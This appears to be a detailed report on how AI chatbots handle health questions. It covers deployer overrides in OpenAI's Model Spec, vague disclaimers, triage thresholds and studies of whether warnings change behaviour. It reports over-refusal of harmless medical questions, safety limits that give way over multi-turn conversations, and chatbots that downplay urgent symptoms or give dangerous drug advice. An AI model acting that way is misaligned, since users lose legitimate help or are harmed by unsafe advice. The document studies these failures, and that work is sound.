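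So if Wan had typed "stop telling me to ask my doctor", ChatGPT should still have followed the rule under the Spec. A deployer, however, can write in the system prompt that the users are hospital pharmacists who want doses without caveats, and the model should comply. The deployer could write the same thing for a chatbot aimed at the general public. The model would have no firm reason to refuse, and only the usage policy would forbid it. OpenAI lets deployers remove the behavioural limit and relies on a contract to prevent misuse. This works as long as OpenAI notices the misuse, and anyone who supplies a model to third parties has the same problem.

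OpenAI was stricter about copyright than about medical advice. In Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 Spec, the rule to respect creators and their rights is a platform rule, which at that time meant one that neither deployers nor users could override. A deployer could therefore switch off the caution about diagnosis but could not allow the chatbot to reproduce protected song lyrics. A reasonable argument for this difference is that hospitals have legitimate uses for direct medical answers, whereas few deployers have a good reason to reproduce other people's songs without permission. OpenAI could instead put the medical rule at system level and lift it itself for deployers who show that their users are clinicians. The checks would be extra work for OpenAI and would slow down small medical companies, but a careless deployer could no longer remove the rule with one sentence.

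### How far the model follows the rule

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind. It also acknowledges that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new setting. OpenAI says the Spec's main audience is people. The Spec describes only the model, but users deal with a whole product that includes memory and monitoring.

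This matters for the fading cautions in the Winters and Nelson cases. The Spec gives the model's own earlier replies no authority, and OpenAI tells the model not to let them influence how it reads the rules. Under that instruction, forty replies about dizziness without a referral should have no effect on the next one. But a written instruction does not stop a model from repeating the pattern of its earlier replies. The Spec is most useful as a standard for checking what the model does. Because OpenAI has published the dizziness example, an outsider can ask ChatGPT the same question at the start of a conversation and again after two hundred messages, and compare both replies with the answer OpenAI approved.

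### Notices on the screen

ChatGPT's standing reminder to check important information doesn't mention health.

Google's notice is more specific but harder to find. Its AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model that appear above ordinary search results. A 2026 Guardian investigation, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that health summaries carry no disclaimer when they first appear. Users see one only if they click "Show more" and read past all the additional advice, and it is in smaller, lighter type. It says that the text is "for informational purposes only", that users should consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

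Google did not dispute the placement. Its spokesperson replied that the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". This helps, because a referral inside the summary reaches people who never click. But the model may omit a referral when one is needed, and the notice is supposed to help in those cases. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford, told the newspaper that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from searching further. The users who most need the notice are therefore the least likely to reach it. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the notice to come first, in type the same size as the rest. An experiment is needed to find out whether people would then read it or act on it.

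Bloomberg Government notes that Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to limit their liability over professional advice. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy puts its main condition on deployers, who must have a qualified professional review output for healthcare uses that affect consumers before it reaches them. Microsoft, by contrast, described the consumer version of Copilot, its general-purpose chatbot, as "for entertainment purposes only" in its 2025 terms and told users not to rely on it for important advice. People who ask about a blood test aren't seeking entertainment, and lay users can't learn from these terms which health questions are safe to ask.

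### Comparing the statements with the promotion

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations, in January 2026. The company said it was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It offered help with understanding test results, preparing for appointments, planning diet and exercise, and comparing insurance. This is the clearest statement of purpose discussed here because it specifies both intended and excluded uses.

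The company's own success stories go beyond that limit. ChatGPT's warning to Ayrin Santoso about her mother's possible stroke was triage, which the statement of purpose does not mention, and its review of Rich Kaplan's medicines came close to treatment. Both answers may have been excellent and well within the Model Spec. But a reader of these stories would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is a good place to ask whether a symptom is serious or whether two medicines are safe to take together.

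According to FindLaw, OpenAI says its older model, GPT-4o, had safeguards designed to identify users in potentially serious medical crises and encourage them to get professional help. Identifying these users involves assessing urgency. OpenAI's reply to Winters, that ChatGPT is not a doctor, is true, but nurses on telephone helplines aren't doctors either, and their job is triage. The reply therefore doesn't establish which tasks the chatbot is fit for.

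The other companies have the same problem to different degrees. Google places its summary above every other result, and that position affects how far users trust it more than the grey disclaimer at the bottom can. In late 2025 Microsoft was promoting Copilot for health questions and for finding a doctor, while its terms described Copilot as being for entertainment. In January 2026 Anthropic began letting American subscribers connect their medical records to Claude. Anthropic asks deployers to have a professional review Claude's output, but no professional does so when one of those subscribers asks Claude about a lab result.

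### Rewriting a vague notice

Google's notice is a good one to rewrite because it is typical. "For informational purposes only" excludes nothing, since a person deciding whether to go to hospital is also looking for information. The advice to consult a professional for "medical advice or a diagnosis" works only if users know when they are asking for either. Someone who types "can it wait until Monday?" may think of it as a practical question. The notice also leaves out which professional to consult and how soon, and it warns of mistakes without explaining how to spot them.

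Here is a replacement, written for an imaginary general-purpose chatbot. Its deployer wants to keep the two uses with the clearest benefits, which are understanding results and preparing for appointments, and to avoid the uses that allegedly hurt Winters, Nelson and Wan.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Who it is for | Adults who want to understand a health topic or get ready to see a clinician. |
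| What it does | It explains conditions, test results and medicine leaflets in plain words. It helps you write down your symptoms and questions. |
| What it does not do | It may tell you to get help, but it never tells you that symptoms can safely wait. It does not tell you which illness you have. It does not tell you to take, stop or change the dose of any medicine or drug. |
| What to do instead | For chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting, a seizure or sudden weakness on one side, call your emergency number now. If other symptoms worry you or get worse, call a doctor's office or nurse line today. Before changing a medicine, ask a pharmacist or the person who prescribed it. |

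The first sentence in the third row matters most, because a flat ban on triage would forbid the chatbot from warning of a possible stroke, which is a judgement about urgency. The wording therefore allows the chatbot to err only towards urging people to seek care. It could have sent Santoso's mother to hospital, but it could not have told Winters that his groin was probably fine. As a result, some people with pulled muscles will call a nurse line unnecessarily, and users will lose reassurance that would often have been correct.

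The statement includes "or drug" because Nelson asked about kratom, which many people would not call a medicine. It also excludes Wan's request for a tapering schedule, and the last row directs her to the people who could have planned one. The statement would have done little for the man who replaced his table salt with bromide, because he had no symptoms and was asking about diet. A deployer could add "or replace a food with a chemical", but adding a phrase for every known accident would soon make the list too long to read.

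Few users will read even this much during a conversation, so the chat screen should show a shorter version: "Explains health topics. Cannot tell you it is safe to wait. Chest pain or trouble breathing: call 911." The full text belongs on the sign-up page and in the help pages.

The deployer then has to make the statement true. It should also put every line of the third row in the system prompt and test whether the model follows it. Marketing has to follow the statement too, so the company can't run an advertisement in which the chatbot tells a customer that a rash is nothing to worry about. If the company wants to run that advertisement, it should move triage to the second row and be ready to show how often the chatbot tells people to wait when they should not.

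## Choosing when to answer, refer or refuse

A statement of purpose takes effect only when the chatbot chooses how to respond to a message. Suppose a user types, "My calf hurts and I'm out of breath. Can it wait until Monday?" The chatbot has at least five options.

| Option | What the person might read |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse | I can't help with medical questions. |
| Give general information | Calf pain has many causes, including strains, cramps and blood clots. |
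| Ask for missing facts | Is the calf swollen? Have you had an operation or a long journey lately? |
| Answer with a referral | This could be a clot, so a doctor should examine you today. |
| Interrupt with an emergency instruction | Call 911 now. |

The last row suits this message best because the two symptoms together are reason enough to get help, and asking more questions would delay it. Different rows are better for other messages.

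### What speaks for and against each reply

Refusal works best when the requested detail is itself the danger, as when Sam Nelson first asked for a strong dose of kratom. Even then, the chatbot can leave out the harmful details and direct the person to care. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which presents a set of high-risk medical test questions, accepts such replies as well as refusals. A bare refusal does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. In the Gallup survey, about a third of the poorest users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. Telling them to "see a professional" is little better than refusing unless the reply names somewhere free or cheap to go.

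Current models seldom refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested models in nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal only if it declined and offered nothing else. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Speakers of those two languages probably have fewer other sources to turn to.

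Refusals can also be inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Google's Gemini with each question three times in identical words, and Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or all three times. A user who notices this will ask again. Chatbots also decline harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals, was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age and got the reply "I'm not able to give medical advice". Participants wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.

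A partial refusal can be worse than a full one because its cautious opening makes the advice that follows look safer than it is. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes answers to questions about eating disorders that open with a warning or recommend a specialist, and then give unsafe diet advice anyway. Such answers were uncommon.

Giving general information is safer than answering questions about symptoms or the care of a condition, though partly because the people who ask for it have less at stake. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 health conversations. An AI grader rated roughly one in five as high-risk. The high-risk share was 8% to 12% for general information and 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or care. These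 ratings are estimates of risk, and nobody knows how many of the users came to harm.

A nurse would ask for missing facts. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage by chatbots, the best reply to a vague symptom may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety precaution, rather than a long answer that mixes self-care, emergency warnings and questions. Ordinary models rarely start this way. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 90% of its first replies contained no question. The same people also tried a version that Google had trained to ask questions. They found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but on average they had no preference about which to use next time. The trial measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show that the advice was better.

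The questions also have to be easy to see. In an earlier round of the Google research, the chatbot scattered its questions through long answers. Only one participant in ten answered any of them directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical.

An emergency instruction is hard to miss when it is the whole reply, but false alarms crowd emergency departments and may teach people to ignore later warnings. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one in 23 of 415 emergency trials. In less urgent cases, they often recommended faster care than necessary.

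### The fall in disclaimers

The best-known study of limits within the conversation covers only disclaimers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) built 500 questions from common health searches, 100 on each of five topics. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, and sent each image with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They put every question and image to the models three times between February and April 2025. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, counts 18 models from five companies.

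An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a physician did not count. An answer that said only "Go to an emergency department now" would therefore have been counted as having no disclaimer.

By this measure, the share of text answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. All the testing took place in 2025.

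One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, stands for the whole of 2022, and its disclaimers were concentrated in one topic.

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models and years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medicine safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Mental health alone accounts for about 16 of the 26 percentage points in the 2022 disclaimer rate. The 2022 model hardly ever gave a disclaimer on medicines, the subject on which Nelson and Wan allegedly got dangerous advice, so the rate for that subject could hardly fall in later models.

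Disclaimer rates also differed widely between companies. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of text answers, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 7.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of that year's 7.5% average. A year later, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers in 2.1% of answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 in none.

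The paper's 2025 average for images, 1.05%, doesn't match its figures for each company. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of the X-rays and over a quarter of the other images, while the other three companies' models were at or near zero. A plain average of those figures is about 10%. OpenAI's disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 34% with GPT-4 Turbo to zero with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the rate for images across the whole group probably fell much less than the reported average suggests.

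### Referrals at different levels of urgency

Reis measured what Sharma and colleagues left out. He sampled 1,000 patient questions from a public collection of more than 100,000 online exchanges between patients and doctors, and kept the 227 in which somebody described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for advice. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of them as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered all 227 questions, and GPT-4o then graded the 908 answers on the five-step scale.

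The four models gave some form of advice to see a professional in 97% of their answers. Plain or urgent referrals made up 88% or 89% of the answers from three of the models and 74% of those from DeepSeek. All four referred more firmly when the questions were more urgent. Of the 213 urgent referrals, 15 were in response to low-urgency questions, and only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions fell short of a plain referral.

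A referral can still be too weak if it doesn't convey urgency. For example, telling someone with a clot in the lungs to make an appointment with their GP is under-triage. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of its 40 answers to high-urgency questions did not tell the person to hurry. The exact count is uncertain because GPT-4o's grades agreed only moderately with those of doctors. Reis also did not check whether the medical content of the answers was correct.

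### Whether the exchange is a loss

The two studies used different questions and models, so they can't by themselves show that referrals replaced disclaimers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted both in the same answers and included models from 2026. They gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. When a relative or the person concerned was asking, the figures were 95% and 14%. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards referred these lay users at least 96% of the time and gave disclaimers in at most 1% of answers.

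Anthropic says it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions, according to a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet none of the nine Claude models that Flathers and colleagues tested gave lay users a disclaimer in more than 5% of answers. Claude may acknowledge its limits in wording that was not counted as a disclaimer, or may do so more often when questions are not about mental health.

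For the person with the sore calf, a well-placed referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it tells them what to do tonight. But replacing the disclaimer with a referral removes a safeguard. A model that mistakes a clot for a strain will probably also leave out the urgent referral, because the referral depends on the same judgement. A disclaimer can appear even when that judgement is wrong, although it helps only if people act on it.

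Referrals can also become as automatic as disclaimers once were. Two of the 19 cases, grief three weeks after a spouse's death and everyday stress, hardly call for treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna referred practically 100% of lay users, so it must have referred nearly all users in these two cases too. Some of the referrals may have been conditional, such as "see someone if this lasts". Human checkers also found referrals less often than the AI grader did, in 74% of a sample against 85%. Still, a user who gets a referral every time can't tell from it whether the current problem is more serious than usual.

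Chatbots still omit referrals when people need them. A researcher on the four-country study read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user when it should have, or played down how serious or urgent the problem was.

### Why disclaimers became rarer

In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. That is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that a company removed disclaimers for this reason.

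Sharma and colleagues found that image models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). However, newer models tend to be more accurate and also differ from older ones in many other ways, so accuracy may not be why they give fewer disclaimers.

There is better evidence that developers' own changes, whatever their motive, drive the rate of refusals and disclaimers. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals clustered by date and by chatbot more than by complaint, which suggests that updates were responsible. In tests by Flathers and colleagues, an early model in Alibaba's Qwen series gave lay users disclaimers in 2% to 8% of answers, Qwen 3.5 Plus in over 90%, and the later Qwen 3.8 Max in 2% to 4%. Growing competence can't easily explain this rise and fall. OpenAI's published rules accept a referral instead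 of a disclaimer, and its recent models behave accordingly.

Flathers and colleagues saw no clear trend across model generations. Disclaimer rates also depend on the questions, so rates from different sets of questions can't be compared. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers to Sharma's mental health questions, but in only 12% to 24% of answers to lay users here.

### Limits that give way after the first answer

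All these rates come from single messages. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested whether chatbots keep to a limit over three messages. In each of its 500 scenarios, a person with a serious illness says they plan to treat it without a doctor, asks about medicines, and then asks two follow-up questions. Across eight models, 26% of first replies were unsafe, meaning they made the plan easier to carry out. After the first follow-up, the share was 63%. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later became unsafe.

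The standard was strict, since confirming a type of drug counted as unsafe even if the reply also urged the person to see a doctor. But the scenarios involved illnesses that are dangerous without a doctor's care, and two physicians who labelled a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the automated grader.

A high disclaimer rate did not predict whether a model would keep to safe limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3 both gave disclaimers in roughly 60% of their answers to lay users in the mental health tests. In Jamil and Schmitt's medication scenarios, Gemini later became unsafe in 96% of the cases it had started safely, the worst result of any model. Grok did so in 24%, the best result.

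Three messages is still far fewer than Wan's 200 a day. The donated ChatGPT histories contain real conversations of every length, and they give little reason to expect newer models to be safer. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less, prolong conversations or prioritize helpfulness, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Their scoring could account for part of the rise, because they score each conversation by its worst reply, and longer conversations have more chances to contain a bad one.

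### When a referral is worth the visit

A chatbot that refers everybody wastes visits, and one that refers too few people misses serious illness. The best balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the symptoms have a serious cause. Suppose a needless visit costs 1 unit, for the evening, the fee and the clinician's time, and a missed serious case costs 50. Telling the person to wait then has an expected cost of 50 × p, and sending them to a doctor costs 1. Referral is the cheaper choice once p exceeds 1/50, or 2%. (Counting the visit only when it proves needless gives 1/51, which is practically the same.)

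The threshold moves with the costs, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Needless visit | Missed case | Refer above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The illness can kill within hours | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| A free nurse line can assess the person first | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| The nearest clinic is a day's journey away | 5 | 50 | 10% |

A missed case probably also does more harm to people with poor access to care, because nobody is likely to catch the mistake next week. If that harm is 250 instead of 50, the threshold is back at 2%, so the last row doesn't by itself justify giving them fewer referrals.

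Some users will ignore advice to seek care. If half of users do, the expected burden of a needless visit and the expected benefit of a necessary one both halve, so the risk of serious illness at which the chatbot should refer someone doesn't change. That threshold should rise if people who receive needless referrals become more likely to ignore necessary ones.

The harder problem is estimating p. Suppose 1,000 people type only "my calf hurts", and ten of them have a clot. Each person's p is 1%, so a chatbot with a 2% threshold for referral tells them all to wait. If a missed clot counts as a loss of 50 and a visit as a loss of 1, the total loss is 500, compared with 1,000 for referring everyone. Now suppose the chatbot asks about breathlessness, swelling and recent journeys, and the answers pick out 100 people who include eight of the ten with clots. Their risk is 8%, and the risk for the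 other 900 is about 0.2%. Referring only the 100 gives a total loss of 200, half from the visits and half from the two missed clots. The questions reduce the loss by more than half with the same threshold.

*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested the two models on cases of low back pain, first without and then with patients' answers to a structured questionnaire. With the answers, the number of safety-risk cases across four dangerous conditions fell from 48 to 16 for ChatGPT and from 38 to 28 for DeepSeek. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants that also handle tasks such as prescription refills, found that the assistants often recommended a level of care without asking enough questions, and that the same model could question one patient thoroughly but act too soon with the next.

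The information a chatbot receives may be slanted. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly twelvefold, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

A chatbot may also fail to use health details it already has. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had part of their collection of conversations graded again, with any health details the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of those first rated safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous after surgery or with an ulcer.

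A chatbot that can't estimate p needs a way to say so. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even accurate models often answered multiple-choice medical questions when they should have abstained. Adding an explicit option to abstain consistently helped, while using a larger model made little difference. Open conversations don't come with a list of options, but a deployer can write an option to abstain into the system prompt: "If you do not know enough to say whether this can wait, say so, ask at most two questions, and tell the person which signs mean they should get help without waiting for your reply."

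## Finding out whether disclaimers change what people do

The decline in disclaimers matters only if disclaimers used to change what people did. According to the MIT Media Lab, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn warns that users can trust health content too easily when it has no disclaimer. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly in online experiments that end before participants either see a doctor or decide not to.

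A disclaimer can protect someone with a sore calf only if they see it, read it, understand that it applies to the chatbot's answer, believe it, and then do something different, such as phoning a nurse. If three quarters of the users who reach each of these five steps complete it, only 24% (0.75 to the fifth power) complete all five.

Experiments measure different outcomes along this chain, and people easily mistake one for another.

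| Outcome | How a researcher could measure it in someone with a sore calf |
| --- | --- |
| Rated trust | Ask how far they trust the chatbot, from 1 to 5 |
| Stated intention | Ask whether they would see a doctor after reading the answer |
| Choice in an experiment | Show them a test question with a chatbot's answer, and record which answer they submit |
| Actual behaviour | Find out whether they went to hospital that night |
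| Health result | Find out whether they had a clot and how much damage it did |

No published field trial has measured the outcome in the last row for disclaimers on a chatbot's health answers. Apart from a few recorded clicks, the experiments below measure only outcomes in the first three rows. Even a randomised controlled trial may measure nothing beyond those. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* describes one in which Dutch adults imagined getting advice from an AI alone or from an AI and a dermatologist together. The trial measured trust and the intention to follow the advice.

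### Noticing the notice

There is little evidence on where to place a disclaimer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice about money, health and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages were 3.23 for small print, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold type, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

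For passages with no disclaimer, people still reported that a disclaimer had moderately influenced them, with an average rating of 3.12, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether a notice affected them. The sample was also small, mostly male and highly educated, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of placement. The study does not settle whether Google should move its notice to the top of its health summaries.

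Repetition is probably a bigger problem than placement. People learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong, which researchers call habituation or alarm fatigue. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) acknowledge in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that the disclaimer they tested might lose its effect with long-term use. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes. Bowen Wan, who sent ChatGPT over 200 messages a day, had the same footer on the screen throughout.

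Experiments also make people read the disclaimer. Participants have nothing else to do on the page, and some researchers keep them there for a few seconds or ask them questions about it. The effects below are therefore probably close to the largest a disclaimer could have.

### Less trust, but the same beliefs

ChatGPT's actual footer, which reminds users to check important information, has had one reasonable test, though on economics rather than health. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), 603 American adults read an article. Most of them read a misleading case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the footer. They trusted AI-generated information and agreed with the article's claims about as much as a group that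 saw no notice.

The experiment had roughly 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. But the data on agreement with the claims were nearly six times as likely if the footer had no effect as if it had one. The result for trust was much less decisive.

Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. They trusted AI-generated information less afterwards, but the article influenced their views about as much as it did without the explanation. Spearing and colleagues suggest that they did not know enough about economics to find the flaws. Someone asking about a sore calf may likewise accept that chatbots make mistakes and still be unable to tell that the answer they got is wrong.

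The largest recent experiment on health notices found a similar gap between trust and judgement. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, recruited 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first worked through cards that each described one risk and gave an example of a bad health answer. Everyone then read the same five ChatGPT answers on health topics, from diabetes to loneliness.

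Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the footer. The difference, 0.45 standard deviations, is one researchers usually call small to medium. Cards about the risks of using AI for health lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general. After seeing the cards, people also leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for companionship when lonely.

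Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health. Confidence was slightly lower, at 3.85 against 3.97, but the difference could be due to chance. People who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge reported more confidence after the cards than similar people who saw only the footer. Those who did badly lost more trust, and their confidence did not change.

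The experiment measured how confident people felt about such decisions but didn't test whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one, so it can't show whether they would decide well. Someone who had overrated their own judgement ought to become less confident. Every group saw a notice, so the results also can't show what the footer itself does.

A label can even make true information seem less credible. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on subjects such as antibiotics and skin cancer. Some people saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the post, which was false as far as the researchers knew. The label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale but did not change how often people clicked for more information.

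Long and colleagues also report that people learned 17% less from labelled posts, but this figure seems to describe the odds of answering a quiz question correctly, not the amount learned. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average. Odds 17% lower would bring that down to about 76%, which is a real drop but only about a quarter of a question out of eight.

Hiding the use of AI also had a drawback. Participants who learned afterwards that the CDC had supposedly used AI without telling anyone rated the agency half a point less trustworthy than people who had seen the label from the start. A company therefore has a reason to disclose its use of AI even if disclosure does not improve anyone's decisions.

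Some people trust a chatbot's information more when it comes with a disclaimer. One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A few such comments can't show how common this reaction is. If it is common, a disclaimer could raise trust in some users while lowering it in others, and the average change in trust would not show either effect.

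### What people say they would do

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, came closer to measuring what people do. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. After each answer, participants said whether they would seek a second opinion.

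The share who would do so ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven answers with a disclaimer, and from a reported 41% to about 88% for the eight without one. The 41% is doubtful, because the reported maximum shares of neutral and negative replies would leave at least 63% in agreement. The ranges overlap so much that the disclaimer was clearly not the main influence.

The 89% came from an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. More than three quarters of participants recognised the advice as inaccurate, so most would presumably have wanted a second opinion without the disclaimer. Four of the eight answers without a disclaimer were inaccurate, compared with only one of the seven with a disclaimer. All participants also saw the answers in the same order. The experiment therefore can't separate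 the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of bad advice.

The study is more useful for showing what people fail to spot. One answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants thought this was accurate. The word "probably" was meant to make the answer tentative, but participants rated it as sounding slightly more confident than the unhedged statement about heartburn (4.3 against 4.0 out of 7). People may not take a single hedging word as a sign of doubt.

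These survey answers are also about imagined symptoms. People with real symptoms may be less likely to get a second opinion than they say, because on a Sunday night it could mean hours in an emergency department and a bill.

### A fixed notice and actual choices

Bo and colleagues measured what people chose when money was at stake, although none of the questions were medical. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas and jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice ended with a fixed reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation.

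This design lets researchers define appropriate reliance exactly. Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They divided the rate at which people switched to advice that was better than their own answer by the rate at which they switched to advice that was no better. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they are not telling them apart, and a higher ratio is better.

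On the logic questions, the reminder raised this ratio significantly. People followed bad advice less and good advice more, but final scores did not differ significantly. On the jars, the reminder did not improve the ratio, and people moved less towards the advice in general.

One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't see the beans in the middle of a jar by looking longer at a photograph. A reminder to verify helps people who have a way to verify. The person with the sore calf can't see whether there is a clot, so a reminder would probably help them less than it would help someone whose lab result comes with a printed normal range.

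### Warnings about one answer

A fixed notice is the same under every answer, whereas a specific warning appears only when there is a reason to doubt the answer, or tells the user which part to doubt. In principle, specific warnings should help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, and the best evidence that they can comes from medical questions.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

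People who saw first-person expressions of doubt agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal wording had weaker effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. This should worry companies whose notices are all impersonal, although it does not prove that first-person wording is better.

The search engine in this experiment expressed doubt at random, so its doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. Accuracy improved anyway. On yes-or-no questions with half the answers right, an equal drop in agreement with right and wrong answers would have left accuracy unchanged, because the gains from rejecting wrong answers would have cancelled the losses from rejecting right ones. The doubt must therefore have reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, presumably because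 it prompted people to think or look something up. Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis is consistent with this.

More detailed warnings have not worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people with university degrees eight medical questions, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind doubtful words.

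| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a source link | Got the question right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The shading increased agreement with the AI. The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, yet they checked sources much less and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere, though it did not make their answers more accurate.

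The weak point may have been the confidence scores, which came from the model. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and a warning tied to the answer can't be more reliable than the method that decides when to show it. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the scores unadjusted because users of such a product would see them that way.

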